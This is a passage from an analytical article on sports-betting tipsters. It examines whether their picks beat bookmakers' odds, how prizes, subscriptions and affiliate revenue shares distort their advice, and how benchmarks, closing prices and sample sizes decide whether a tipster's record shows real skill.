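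It is harder to judge what odds a bettor could have got. Oddsportal archives only the average odds at the time of each tip, and Brown and Reade regard the returns they calculate as a lower bound because a bettor could have looked for the best odds. They add that bookmakers whose odds are out of line may refuse large stakes or cancel bets. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes a strategy of betting with any bookmaker whose odds are well above the average across bookmakers, which it treats as a highly accurate forecast. The researchers warn that bookmakers can restrict customers who succeed at this.

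Their work also suggests that average odds are a demanding test for a tipster. But followers can't see which pick most tipsters favour until the tipsters have posted, and by then the odds may have moved. This could explain why Reade's earlier study of Oddsportal picks on English football, which used odds from just before kick-off, found no gain from following the majority. The two studies also cover different sports, so the comparison is not conclusive.

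Oddsportal members can see earlier tips before posting their own. If four people copy a fifth, the site shows five tipsters in agreement but reflects only one opinion. Davis-Stober notes that when people see each other's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the crowd can become less accurate. Brown and Reade suspect that hiding earlier tips would raise the returns. If so, their result understates what independent tipsters could achieve.

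Even at face value, 1.317% is a thin profit. It comes from 68,339 bets over five years, or about 38 a day. A follower who staked €10 on each would have made 13 cents per bet on average. If a service charged €50 a month for the same picks, a subscriber would have to bet about €3,800 a month to cover the fee.

The Oddsportal tips were free, and members competed only for a place in the rankings, though that competition may have encouraged them to use information that others lacked. Brown and Reade's study is therefore good evidence that amateurs' picks contain information missing from average odds, but much weaker evidence on whether a customer could buy that information at a worthwhile price.

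### Predicting the exact score

Reade and colleagues looked for added information in a harder task, predicting the exact score of a football match. Even the most common score, 1–1, occurs only about 11% of the time. They studied all 760 Premier League matches in the 2016/17 and 2017/18 seasons and compared bookmakers' odds on each score with four other sources:

- the picks of Mark Lawrenson, the BBC's pundit
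- the picks of Paul Merson, the pundit at Sky Sports
- the picks of 200 players of Superbru, an online prediction game, treated as a crowd
- a statistical model of how many goals each team is likely to score.

Reade and colleagues treated every possible score in every match as a separate event, which gave 61,560 observations. They then tested whether each source helped explain the errors in the odds, and whether the odds helped explain the errors in each source. The table gives the size of the t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With so many observations, they counted only values of 3.8 or more as significant.

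| Source | Source explains errors in the odds | Odds explain errors in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrenson | 7.1 | 24.0 |
| Superbru crowd | 5.9 | 15.4 |
| Merson | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Statistical model | 8.8 | 1.8 |

By this test, the odds contained everything useful in Merson's picks, but not everything useful in Lawrenson's or the crowd's. The odds were much more informative about the pundits' mistakes than the pundits' picks were about the odds. Lawrenson's picks also improved on the statistical model, but the odds did not. Reade and colleagues conclude that combining picks and probabilities would probably give the best forecasts.

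There are two reasons to doubt that Lawrenson knew something the bookmakers didn't. First, the odds understated the chance of the likeliest scores. Reade and colleagues' estimates imply that a score with a 10% chance according to the odds happened about 11.4% of the time. Pundits nearly always pick likely scores, so their picks would tend to coincide with the bookmakers' errors even if the pundits had no information of their own. A test that let the weight on the odds vary, as Brown and Reade's does, would have accounted for this.

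Second, the t-statistics are probably too large. The standard errors appear to treat all scores as equally unpredictable, but the result of a pick with a 12% chance varies far more than that of a typical score with a chance of about 1%. Lawrenson predicted about 92 of the 760 scores correctly, and luck alone could easily have moved that number by nine either way. A rough correction divides his t-statistic by three, which lowers it to about 2.4, well below the researchers' threshold. Brown and Reade's standard errors allow for such differences, so their result does not have this problem.

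Betting returns support the same conclusion. Bookmakers' margins on exact scores were about 12%, so someone betting with no information would expect to lose about 11%. Bets on Lawrenson's scores would have lost 10.9% in the first season and 8.3% in the second. Bets on Merson's would have lost 4.2% and then 33.3%, and bets on the average Superbru player's scores would have lost more than 20% in both seasons.

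Lawrenson did better at picking winners. A bettor who backed only the results his scores implied, at the best odds available, would have made 19.7% in the first season and 4.4% in the second. The average Superbru player would have made about 2.5% in each, so the best odds explain only a small part of Lawrenson's profit. This is more evidence that he may be one of the exceptions among pundits, although luck could shift the average return over 760 bets by about five percentage points either way.

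According to a University of Reading summary of a related study, 150 amateurs who predicted every Premier League score in 2017/18 became less accurate when they revised their picks, whatever their average ability. They generally changed the number of goals by too much. If the same is true of tipsters, a pick that changes close to kick-off is not necessarily better informed.

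## How tipsters are paid and what that does to their picks

The studies above treat each pick as the tipster's honest judgement. But tipsters who depend on a reputation, a prize, subscription fees or a bookmaker's commission may gain by publishing something else, and their picks can then reveal less than the tipsters know. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains how this happens with reputations and prizes. It is about economists who predict growth or company profits, but the reasoning applies to tipsters too.

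A tipster can combine public information with private information. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the more reliable one. Suppose public information suggests that the home team will win by one goal, the tipster's own research suggests three, and both are equally reliable. The honest forecast is then two goals, and a tipster whose pay depended only on the size of the error would publish it.

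### Reputation

In the reputation model, customers pay more for tipsters they believe are well informed. After the match, they judge how good a tipster's private information was by comparing the forecast with the result.

Suppose everybody expects a team to win by one goal, and a tipster's research points to three. An honest tipster would forecast two, halfway between them, and customers who assume the tipster is honest can work out from that forecast that the research pointed to three. But the tipster thinks a two-goal win is the most likely result, and would like customers to believe that the research pointed to two. An honest tipster with that research would forecast 1.5, so this tipster also says 1.5, which is closer to what everybody already expected.

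Customers who understand that forecasters want to look skilled will allow for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then cannot convey everything they know. In their worked example, forecasters reveal only whether their private information is above or below the public expectation. The reports are unbiased, but the wish to look skilled makes them less informative.

This result assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. Well-informed people tend to differ more from the public expectation, so forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate how much they differ from it. People learn about their own ability over time, which may be why Lamont found in a 2002 study that older economic forecasters strayed further from the consensus.

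### Prizes and league tables

In the contest model, many forecasters compete, and those closest to the truth share a prize. Most forecasts stay near the public expectation, so a forecaster who moves slightly further from it than their honest forecast is almost as likely to be right but will share the prize with fewer people. Everyone therefore gives their private information too much weight.

The table shows how much weight private information gets in each case. Here r is the reliability of the private information relative to the public information, so r = 1 when the two are equally reliable.

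| Forecast | Weight on private information | Weight when r = 1 | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | r / (1 + r) | 50% | 2.00 goals |
| Reputation, if customers assume honesty | (r / (1 + r))² | 25% | 1.50 goals |
| Contest | (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2 | 62% | 2.24 goals |

The distortion can be much larger when tipsters must name a single outcome. Suppose an organiser splits €1,000 among everyone who names the result of a match. The favourite has a 50% chance, the draw 30% and the outsider 20%. Eighty rivals have backed the favourite and four have backed the outsider. One more tipster can expect to earn:

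- 50% × €1,000 / 81 = €6.17 by backing the favourite
- 20% × €1,000 / 5 = €40 by backing the outsider.

The tipster should back the outsider despite knowing that it will probably lose.

If rivals notice this too, they will move to the less popular outcomes. With 100 tipsters, nobody gains by switching once 50 back the favourite, 30 the draw and 20 the outsider, because each tipster then earns €10 on average. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite earlier work in which forecasters with no private information likewise spread their picks in line with the public probabilities.

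If all 100 tipsters backed the favourite, they would be right 50% of the time. When they spread their picks in proportion to each contender's chance of winning, they are right 38% of the time on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), though they know just as much. So when tipsters compete for a shared prize, a low hit rate is weak evidence that they know little.

League tables that rank tipsters by return also favour those who pick at long odds. Oddsportal's table can be limited to members with at least 50 predictions. Suppose two members with no skill each make 50 picks at fair odds. The one who always picks at 2.00 needs 38 winners for a return of 50% or more, and has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting them. The one who always picks at 10.00 needs only eight winners and has a 12% chance.

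Yet Oddsportal members lean towards favourites, as the first section reported, so tipsters don't always respond to an incentive to back outsiders. Perhaps a place in a table without prizes is too weak a reward, or members simply enjoy being right.

The best forecaster in a contest may also want to make cautious predictions. Thilagar, Chen and Karger (2025) note that when contests rank competitors by total score, weaker ones often win by chance, and competitors can improve their chance of winning by misreporting in ways that worsen their expected score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) gives a counterexample suggesting that the strongest competitor benefits from moving predictions closer to the prior, the starting estimate that everyone shares. This makes sense for someone likely to win on skill unless luck intervenes. Ottaviani and Sørensen's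 model leaves this out because its contestants are all equally well informed.

### Why exaggeration can help the average

Contests make each forecaster less accurate but can make their average forecast more accurate. When public and private information are equally reliable, the contest formula implies that a contestant's expected squared error is about 6% larger than an honest forecaster's. With a very large number of forecasters, the expected squared error of the average forecast is about 42% smaller in a contest than under honest forecasting.

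Each honest forecast gives half its weight to the same public information. Averaging the forecasts cancels out their private errors, which differ, but not the public error they share. The best average would therefore give public information very little weight, and exaggeration moves the average in that direction by cutting the weight from 50% to 38%. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for a contest with a single prize, even when forecasters' private information is correlated.

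Brown and Reade suggest that this may partly explain why Oddsportal's crowd added information to the odds. They describe the site as effectively an endless forecasting contest, which gives members more reason to ignore public information than market traders have. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the members' preference for favourites is some evidence against it. If it is right, contest tips are more useful combined than singly, because someone who follows a single contestant gets exaggerated picks that have not been averaged with others.

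### Evidence on herding and standing apart

Honest forecasters with different information also disagree, so widely differing forecasts don't prove exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen recommend checking whether forecasters' errors are related to their forecasts. Forecasters who exaggerate tend to be too high when they predict above the public expectation and too low when they predict below it. Those who herd show the opposite pattern, and honest forecasters show neither.

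Most studies of professional forecasters find exaggeration, most clearly among financial analysts who predict company earnings. Keane and Runkle questioned the significance of some of these findings because one unexpected event can make all the forecasters wrong in the same direction. Later studies that allowed for this still found strong exaggeration. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, also found that forecasters scattered their predictions away from the consensus.

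The evidence on tipsters is thinner. Deschamps and Gergaud (2008) studied professional racing tipsters in *Efficiency in Horse Race Betting Markets*. According to Brown and Reade, their tips varied widely and ignored public information, like those of the newspaper tipsters in the previous section. Contestants would tip this way, but so would careless tipsters, or ones who think favourites bore readers.

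An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher sets the pay. In *Experimental Evidence on Forecaster (anti-) Herding in Sports Markets* (Bühren, Meyer and Pierdzioch, 2020), participants forecast German Bundesliga matches. Some competed for a winner-takes-all prize, while others were in a scheme that paid the most accurate forecasters equally. Participants tended to move away from the consensus, and the more they did so, the less accurate they were on average.

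However, the winner-takes-all prize reduced this tendency and improved the forecasts, while the contest model predicts the opposite. Both schemes paid only the most accurate forecasters, so the experiment compares two kinds of contest and can't show how people forecast when they have no rivals. The evidence that forecasters set their forecasts apart from other people's is better than the evidence that prizes make them do so.

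### Subscriptions

A subscriber who stakes £1,000 a month and earns a 2% return after the margin makes £20, which does not cover a £30 fee. In 1995, paid racing tip services cost at least £99 a month, according to Kendall's summary of a study by Vaughan Williams. A subscriber earning 2% would have had to stake £4,950 a month to cover a £99 fee. The same arithmetic applies to a subscription for AI forecasts.

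The seller's income depends on the number of subscribers, so picks matter to the seller only if they persuade people to join or stay. A month's results are a poor guide to quality. Suppose a service sends 20 picks a month at odds of 1.90. If each pick has a 50% chance of winning, followers lose 5% of their stakes on average, but they still make a profit before the fee in 41% of months. If the picks are good enough to return an average profit of 2%, that rises to 54% of months. Many customers will therefore make a profit in their first month with a worthless service, or leave a good one after a losing month.

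A seller who wants subscribers to renew has reasons to choose picks that feel successful. Backing favourites raises the hit rate, and frequent picks make the fee look like better value. Sellers can also leave losing picks out of their advertised record. According to InterGame's *ANJ urges French bettor caution over betting tipsters*, the French gambling regulator says some sellers display a luxurious lifestyle on social networks to attract subscribers.

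Someone with profitable picks can have good reasons to sell them instead of betting. A tipster who makes 2% and stakes £50,000 a month earns £1,000 on average, with a real risk of losing money in any given month, and bookmakers may restrict the account. A hundred subscribers paying £30 a month bring in £3,000 whether or not the picks win. But a tipster with no skill can earn the same £3,000, so customers can't judge the picks from the fact that someone charges for them.

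Even when a tipster has information, each new subscriber adds to the tipster's income but also places bets that shorten the odds for the others. The tipster could protect subscribers by limiting their number and charging each one more, but then only people who bet large amounts could recover the fee.

Customers of paid tipsters appear to rely on them heavily. Hing, Rockloff and colleagues (2024), in *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm*, surveyed 1,015 Australians who bet online at least once a fortnight. The roughly 11% who used paid tipsters reported that the tipsters' information influenced most or almost all of their bets.

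### Affiliate contracts

Many tipsters charge followers nothing because a bookmaker pays them. Hing and colleagues describe the main types of contract in a study commissioned by a partnership of Australian governments. Under some contracts, the bookmaker pays a fixed sum when a new customer registers or makes a first deposit. Under a revenue share, the most common type, the tipster receives a percentage of the customer's losses, typically 25% to 40%, for as long as the customer keeps betting with that bookmaker. Hybrid contracts raise the commission as the tipster brings in more customers.

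Journalists found similar terms in Britain and Ireland. Lamble's *The social media tipsters who win when you lose* (2016) puts the usual share at around 30%. The Irish Times' *How online tipsters make a profit when punters lose* gives a range of 20% to 40% and cites the 25% that Paddy Power advertised on its website.

The share applies to all the customer's bets, whether or not the tipster recommended them. When customers win, the bookmaker deducts money from the affiliate's account. The affiliate doesn't have to pay a negative balance out of pocket, but earns nothing until customers' later losses have covered it. Some bookmakers instead cancel the negative balance at the end of the month.

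Tipsters on fixed payments have no direct stake in whether a pick wins. They earn most from picks that make people open an account, such as a bet with a very large payout on a popular match. Tipsters on a revenue share also earn more if followers choose bets with a high bookmaker margin, such as accumulators.

With a 5% margin on each match, a bettor loses an average of 4.8% of the stake on a single bet (1 − 1/1.05) and 21.6% on a five-leg accumulator (1 − (1/1.05)⁵). If a follower stakes €10, a tipster who receives 30% of the follower's losses earns an average of 14 cents from the single bet and 65 cents from the accumulator.

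That comparison assumes the same stake on both. A follower who put €10 on each of the five matches separately would lose €2.38 on average, slightly more than the €2.16 on the accumulator. Accumulators therefore pay the affiliate more per euro staked, but not more per match. They may also attract more money. An employee of a large tipping company told The Irish Times that accumulators are the most popular bets because they promise the biggest winnings, and that few people bet at short odds.

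A contract that cancels negative balances gives affiliates another reason to prefer long odds. Suppose 1,000 followers each stake €10 on a tip and place no other bets that month. The tip is either a single bet at odds of 2.00 or an accumulator of five such bets at 32.00, again with a 5% margin on each.

| Tip | Chance of winning | Followers' average loss | Tipster's average income, balance carried over | Tipster's average income, balance cancelled |
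|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 47.6% | €476 | €143 | €1,571 |
| Five-leg accumulator | 2.4% | €2,165 | €649 | €2,927 |

When the accumulator wins, the followers collect a total of €310,000 and the tipster's account falls by €93,000. If the bookmaker cancels the negative balance, the tipster keeps the income from all the losing months without bearing the loss from the winning one. In practice followers also place other bets, which would reduce the gap between the last two columns, especially for singles.

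Some tipsters reach the same odds through a "rolling challenge". The follower bets €10 to win back €20, stakes the €20 to win back €40, and continues until the pot reaches a target. Five successful steps at 2.00 turn €10 into €320, the same return as the accumulator, with the same 2.4% chance. The owner of InPlay Man, a tipping account with 57,400 followers, told The Irish Times that if a challenge succeeds, thousands more people follow the next one, and if it fails, the tipster collects a share of followers' losses.

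Tipsters often promote an accumulator together with a bookmaker's €10 free bet for new customers. Long odds are usually the better choice for a free bet, because most free bets pay out the winnings but not the stake. At the odds above, the free bet is worth about €4.76 on the single and €7.59 on the accumulator. The tipster profits later if the customer keeps betting on accumulators with their own money.

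### Whether affiliates tip losers on purpose

Contracts that pay affiliates from their customers' losses are well documented, but the claim that tipsters deliberately choose losing picks is mostly hearsay. Charlie, a 19-year-old tipster with more than 70,000 Twitter followers, told Lamble that he had seen otherwise good tipsters give followers a run of winning bets and then lose the last one on purpose, but he offered no proof of intent. Charlie himself received sign-up payments and 30% of his users' losses, but denied that this made him research his tips less. He said the sign-up money was enough and he could not risk disappointing his followers.

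InPlay Man's owner, who had given up affiliate work partly for moral reasons, thought it was "just as hard to purposely tip losers as it is winners". This is right if the odds are accurate. Followers lose roughly the bookmaker's margin on average, whichever single bet a tipster picks at that margin. To make them lose more, the tipster would have to know which bets the bookmaker had mispriced, and someone who knew that could make money by betting. An affiliate who wants followers to lose more therefore has little to gain from trying to pick losing teams. It is much easier to recommend bets with higher margins, such as accumulators and outsiders, or simply more bets.

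Accumulators may explain tipsters' large losses even if the tipsters act in good faith. Makinde and colleagues studied three Nigerian tipsters who lost about 25% of the money they staked. A six-leg accumulator with a 5% margin on each leg loses 25.4% on average, even if the person choosing the legs is as good as the market.

Affiliates promote such bets heavily. The Irish Times found a tipping firm with nearly 600,000 Twitter followers repeatedly posting links to an accumulator at 103/1 (decimal odds of 104). The links led to a page with 17 bookmakers' advertisements for new customers. An employee of a large tipping company told the newspaper that the company stood to make €70,000 to €90,000 a month from customers' losses.

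Hing and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on affiliates. They examined the websites and Twitter accounts of ten affiliates. The affiliates posted 1,473 tweets in two weeks, most of which linked to betting tips. Most of the websites did not make the affiliate's commercial relationship with bookmakers obvious. Where it was visible, reviews favoured the bookmakers who paid the affiliate. Bettors in the survey said that messages from paid tipsters and free information services, such as tipping and odds comparison sites, were more likely to make them bet than messages from bookmakers.

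The researchers conclude that revenue shares encourage affiliates to maximise bettors' losses. That follows from the contracts, but the researchers did not measure whether affiliates' picks lose more than other people's. They could interview only four affiliates, and they couldn't always identify affiliates, so their survey asked about paid tipsters and free information services instead. Their strongest result comes from an experiment in which 99 bettors opted out of bookmakers' direct messages and 150 did not. Those who opted out placed 23% fewer bets and spent 39% less over two weeks. This is good evidence that gambling marketing increases betting, but the messages came from bookmakers, not tipsters.

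Joseph Buchdahl, a betting analyst who has worked with affiliate schemes since the early 2000s, defended revenue shares to The Irish Times. If a customer is going to lose €100, he asked, what difference does it make whether the bookmaker keeps all of it or gives €30 to an affiliate? He thinks the moral problem begins when affiliates mislead people into losing more. Buchdahl tells visitors to his website that he earns money from their losses, and says he can do so because almost nobody has the skill to beat the bookmaker in the long run.

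Buchdahl's argument works only if the customer would have lost the €100 anyway, but bookmakers pay affiliates to bring in people who would otherwise have bet less, or with a competitor. The argument is also hard to reconcile with selling tips as a way to win, as Buchdahl partly admits when he grants that some people might call his position hypocritical.

### What regulators and bookmakers have done

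In 2016 British tipsters faced few rules. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, told Lamble that it did not oversee affiliates. Two bookmakers' associations said tipsters were outside their remit, and the Advertising Standards Authority was only starting to consider whether to get involved.

After the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, began to investigate gambling spam in late 2016, the commission's chief executive warned bookmakers that they were ultimately responsible if their affiliates broke the rules. Racing Post's *Sky Bet end affiliate programme as regulatory pressure mounts* reports that Sky Betting & Gaming closed its British affiliate programme in 2017, saying it wanted more control over its marketing. The closure did not affect Oddschecker, an odds comparison website the company owned.

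Australia has taken a similar approach. Bookmakers need a licence and answer for what their affiliates do, but affiliates don't need a licence. Regulators told Hing and colleagues that this left them with no direct authority over affiliates, and they had to rely on complaints to find out about breaches. The researchers recommended much stricter regulation of affiliate marketing or a complete ban.

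InterGame reports that France's gambling regulator and consumer protection directorate consider it misleading to make any claim that a service increases the chances of winning in games of chance, and that sellers who do so could face criminal prosecution. Their warning covers both free and paid advice. The warning is reasonable for the typical seller, but taken literally it goes further than the evidence on sports betting, since the picks on which most Oddsportal members agreed won slightly more often than their odds implied.

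Buchdahl prefers compulsory disclosure to a ban on affiliate programmes. He wants affiliates to tell customers that they earn money when customers lose, and tipsters to say that their advice will probably lose money in the long run. Disclosure would help followers judge a tip, but the tipster would still earn more from accumulators. A ban on revenue shares would remove that incentive, but tipsters could still earn fixed payments for new accounts, which would give them a reason to post whichever bets attract the most attention.

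## Which price and how many bets make a fair test

A tipster can make a poor record look good without inventing bets, by choosing an easy benchmark, counting each pick at odds few followers could get, or advertising only the good months. Researchers can do the same by accident, and some of the studies above disagree because they used different prices and sample sizes.

### What beating each benchmark proves

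Studies of tipsters use at least six benchmarks. The table ranks them roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Benchmark | What a tipster who beats it has shown |
|---|---|
| Random picks | Some knowledge of the sport, or just a habit of backing favourites |
| Always the home team | More than the knowledge that home teams tend to win |
| Always the favourite | More than anyone can read from a list of odds |
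| Average odds | The picks win more often than a typical bookmaker's price implies |
| Best odds | The picks add something to what a bettor gains by shopping around |
| Closing price | The tipster knew something before the market did, or something the market never learned |

Random picks are a weak benchmark because they include many outsiders, which tend to lose bettors more per pound staked than favourites do (the favourite-longshot bias). Liam Williams's *Spotting The Wisdom In The Crowds* (2012) analysed 521,988 tips that 2,181 members of the website TennisInsight posted between 2008 and 2011. About 70% of the members picked winners significantly more often than a coin toss would, but only 4% made a significant profit. Random bets on matches from the later part of the data would have lost 8.1% at the best closing odds, while backing the favourite every time a member posted a tip would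 have lost only about 1.5%. A tipster with no knowledge of tennis could therefore beat random picks by six or seven percentage points by backing favourites.

Some experts do not even manage that. Gambling Harm Support SA's *Can Expert Tipsters beat Randomness?* describes a study of 4,500 imaginary $2 bets, placed at closing odds on about 1,200 Australian football games over six years. The experts picked more winners than a random number generator but earned no more money, like the Norwegian experts in the earlier study.

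Backing the favourite is a harder benchmark to beat, but only if the comparison uses returns. The average TennisInsight member won about 9 percentage points less often than someone backing favourites with the same stakes, but the member's return was 0.25 percentage points higher, a difference that luck could easily explain.

A researcher who calculates the return on picks at the best odds has to compare it with the return on other bets at those odds, since in Reade's English data even backing every outcome was slightly profitable. Brown and Reade's 1.317% return is more impressive because they used average odds, at which the average bet lost money.

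A tipster can beat the closing price in two ways. One is to recommend a bet before its odds shorten, for example at 2.10 when it closes at 1.95, which shows that the tipster spotted the value before the market price adjusted. The other, probably much rarer, is to profit from bets placed at the closing odds, which shows that even the final price didn't fully reflect what the tipster knew.

### One pick at three prices

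Suppose an outcome has a true chance of 50%, so fair odds are 2.00. A tipster recommends it at 2.10. By the time followers open a betting app, the odds have fallen to 2.00, and at kick-off they are 1.95.

| Who bets | Odds | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| The tipster, or the first follower | 2.10 | +5% |
| A typical follower a few minutes later | 2.00 | 0% |
| Someone who bets at kick-off | 1.95 | −2.5% |

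All three returns are correct, but they measure different things. The 5% shows that the tipster found a mispriced bet. A typical subscriber earns 0% before the fee and loses money after it. The −2.5% matches the loss from the margin alone, so by kick-off the price already reflected whatever the tipster knew.

Tipsters advertise the 5%, and they may do so honestly. The British racing site Geegeez calls tipster Hugh Taylor's results superb and, to a degree, legitimate. But it says the prices disappear in seconds, bookmakers quickly restrict the accounts of people who do get them, and nobody can match the results for long. The Racing Post has stopped publishing an advised price for its Pricewise tips because the market moves overnight while the newspaper is being printed.

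Kendall describes how a tipping service's advised prices can distort its record. The service might tell customers to bet only at 4/1 or better, and then count a winner that almost nobody could back at 4/1. It might also claim 6/1 because one bookmaker offered it for a few seconds. For a customer, a fair record would use odds still on offer several minutes after the tip went out, at a bookmaker willing to take the bet.

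### The case for the closing price

By kick-off, bettors have had time to react to injuries, team sheets and each other. *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* (Miller and Rapach, 2013) compared three point spreads for each American football game. One agent set the first at the start of the week, eight to ten agents shaped the second on Tuesday, and the wider public shaped the last by game time. Encompassing tests showed that the spreads became more informative during the week. Gandar and colleagues had found the same in basketball within a single day.

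The closing price also gives an estimate of what a bet was worth:

expected return = odds taken × closing probability − 1

In the example above, the closing probability is 50% after removing the margin, so the tip at 2.10 had an expected return of 2.10 × 0.5 − 1, or 5%, whether or not it won.

Whelan's *The Truth about Closing Line Value* provides data to check this formula. He collected odds from about ten American bookmakers at a time on 3,670 NBA basketball games, starting a day before each game and ending ten minutes before it. He then sorted the quotes into ten equal groups by how far they beat the closing odds, which bettors call closing line value. Quotes in the second-best group beat the closing odds by 5% on average. The typical loss from the margin in this market is 4.5%, so the formula predicts a return of 1.05 × 0.955 − 1, or about 0.3%, and the actual return was 0.2%.

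Whelan wrote the article to correct a popular belief that anyone who beats the closing odds will win in the long run. Gadoon Kyrollos, a professional gambler known as Spanky, has said that beating them guarantees success, but has also said that the gain must cover the margin. In Whelan's data, a bettor needed to beat the closing odds by about 4.7% to break even. Of the five groups of quotes that beat them, three made no profit, and only the top tenth of quotes made a large one, 11.4%. A tipster who advertises positive closing line value may therefore have some skill and still lose customers' money.

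Hubáček and Šír found that basketball odds, which in the later seasons were closing prices from Pinnacle, a bookmaker with a reputation for accuracy, very closely matched how often teams won. Evidence from football also mostly supports using closing odds, at least Pinnacle's. Networked's *A view from the Pinnacle* tests them on 22 European football leagues, using bets where another bookmaker offered higher odds than Pinnacle's closing probability justified. From the 2019/20 season onward, the 23,418 such bets would have returned 4.3% if Pinnacle's probabilities were right, and they returned 3.5%. This is a demanding test of Pinnacle because it selects matches where a rival disagreed, and the rival will sometimes have been right.

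### The case against the closing price

The closing price isn't always better than an earlier one. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) reports that the opening spread had a slightly smaller average squared error than the closing spread, though the difference was not statistically significant. The spread moved by one point or less in about 80% of the 2,560 games. This is compatible with Miller and Rapach's finding, because game results typically differ from the spread by about ten points, which makes a half-point improvement hard to see.

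Prices can also move too far or not far enough. In a Harvard thesis, Bouchard (2019) found that betting lines that moved further between opening and closing were less accurate on average, and suggested that bettors overreact to news. Another possible reason is that lines move most in games that are hard to predict.

The opposite seems to happen in pool betting, where all the stakes go into one pot and the winners share what remains after the operator's cut. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (2025) finds that contenders whose odds shortened in the last five minutes earned better returns than their final odds implied. At typical odds, a 10% movement in those minutes was associated with a difference in returns about 14 times as large as that associated with a 10% difference in final odds. The last bettors apparently had information that the final odds did not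 fully reflect.

Networked found a larger problem in recent football odds. Since the 2023/24 season, 6,806 bets chosen by Pinnacle's closing odds returned 1.9% instead of the expected 4.2%. The newsletter suggests that this could be due to luck, a decline in Pinnacle's accuracy, or bettors who exploit gaps between bookmakers and push Pinnacle's odds away from its own estimate. Luck is plausible. If the return on each bet has a standard deviation of about 150%, typical for odds a little above 3.00, the average over 6,806 bets has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with a shortfall of 2.3 points.

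Anyone who uses closing odds as probabilities also has to remove the margin, and *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* points out that few researchers have studied how best to do this. The choice of method can decide whether a tipster looks skilled. Suppose a tipster recommends an outsider at 10.00, and the match closes at 9.50 for the outsider and 1.06 for the favourite. Dividing each side's inverse odds by their total gives the outsider a 10.0% chance, so the tip's expected return was about +0.4%. The power conversion puts most of the margin on the outsider and gives it a 6.7% chance, which makes the expected return −33%.

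In a thin market, where few people bet, the closing price may reflect only a handful of opinions. The closing price is therefore weakest as a benchmark in the markets where tipsters with local knowledge have their best chance of beating it. Any profit there is also hard to collect, because bookmakers accept only small bets and bettors on prediction markets can stake only as much as others are willing to match.

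Limits on winning accounts cause a similar difficulty. Networked explains that most bookmakers make their money from customers who keep losing, and ban or limit those who win. Their odds reflect winners' information only if they copy a bookmaker or exchange that accepts winners' bets. Beating the closing odds of a bookmaker with strict limits is an easier test than beating Pinnacle's, and a tipster's followers may not get the odds at the stricter bookmaker for long.

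Finally, a tipster with many followers can move the closing price. Suppose an outcome has a true chance of 47.6% and a bookmaker offers 2.00, so a bet loses 4.8% on average. A popular tipster recommends it, and followers' bets push the odds down to 1.86. The tipster has beaten the closing odds by about 7.5% without any information. Other bettors have a reason to back the opposite side, which would push the odds back up, but in a thin market they may not do so.

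If the tipster does know something, the same process works against them, because the closing price absorbs their information. A researcher who compares the picks with that price alone will conclude that they added nothing. Right Angle Sports, the American service whose subscribers have about 20 seconds to act, would be hard to judge by closing odds for both reasons. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can compare how often the picks win with the probability implied by the closing odds. If followers pushed the odds without good reason, the picks will win less often than that.

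### How many bets it takes

Results from actual bets avoid all these problems, but they require a very large sample. The return on a single bet at even odds has a standard deviation of about 100%, so the standard error of the average return is 100% divided by the square root of the number of bets. The usual 95% test requires the average to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To tell a 2% edge from zero, a tipster therefore needs (1.96 × 100 / 2)² bets, or about 9,600, which takes more than 18 years at ten picks a week.

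Even after 9,600 bets, a tipster with a true edge of 2% would pass the test only about half the time, because the observed return falls below 2% as often as it falls above. The tipster would need about 19,600 bets to pass four times out of five.

Longer odds make results more variable. The table shows roughly how many bets it takes for an average return of a given size to pass the 95% test.

| Odds | 2% return | 5% return | 10% return |
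|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2,400 | 400 | 100 |
| 2.00 | 9,600 | 1,500 | 400 |
| 5.00 | 38,400 | 6,100 | 1,500 |
| 10.00 | 86,400 | 13,800 | 3,500 |

Large losses can be luck too. Makinde and colleagues report an average loss of 74% on bets at odds above 100, which made up less than a quarter of their 5,467 slips. For 1,250 bets at odds of 200, the standard error is about 40 percentage points, so the true loss could be far smaller than 74%. A heavy loss is still likely, because bookmakers' margins on such long accumulators are large.

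Small samples also produce many winners by luck. Suppose 1,000 tipsters have no skill and lose 2.3% on average at odds near 2.00, about the same as the average bet in Brown and Reade's data. After 500 bets each, about 305 would show a profit. The best would typically show a return of about 12%, and about seven would pass the 95% test. After 5,000 bets each, roughly 50 would be in profit.

Professional gamblers like the closing price because it removes most of this luck. Suppose a tipster's picks are worth 2% on average by the formula above, with a standard deviation of 5 points from pick to pick. About 25 picks would then be enough to distinguish the average from zero, compared with 9,600 using only wins and losses. The smaller sample is enough only if the closing price is accurate, so a careful test would use that price for an early verdict and then check that the picks win as often as it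 implies.

### Deleted losers, new accounts and the best record

These calculations assume that the record is complete. A tipster who wins 48 of 100 picks at even odds has a return of −4%. By deleting ten losing picks, the tipster can show 48 wins out of 90 and a return of +6.7%.

Selective posting can greatly inflate a tipster's apparent win rate. Makinde and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Houghton and Moss, which found that only about 20% of the "expert" picks promoted on Twitter won. Affiliates publicised roughly 20% of their wins and fewer than 2% of their losses. Out of 1,000 such picks, a follower would see about 40 of the 200 winners and fewer than 16 of the 800 losers, and might conclude that the tipster wins more than 70% of the time.

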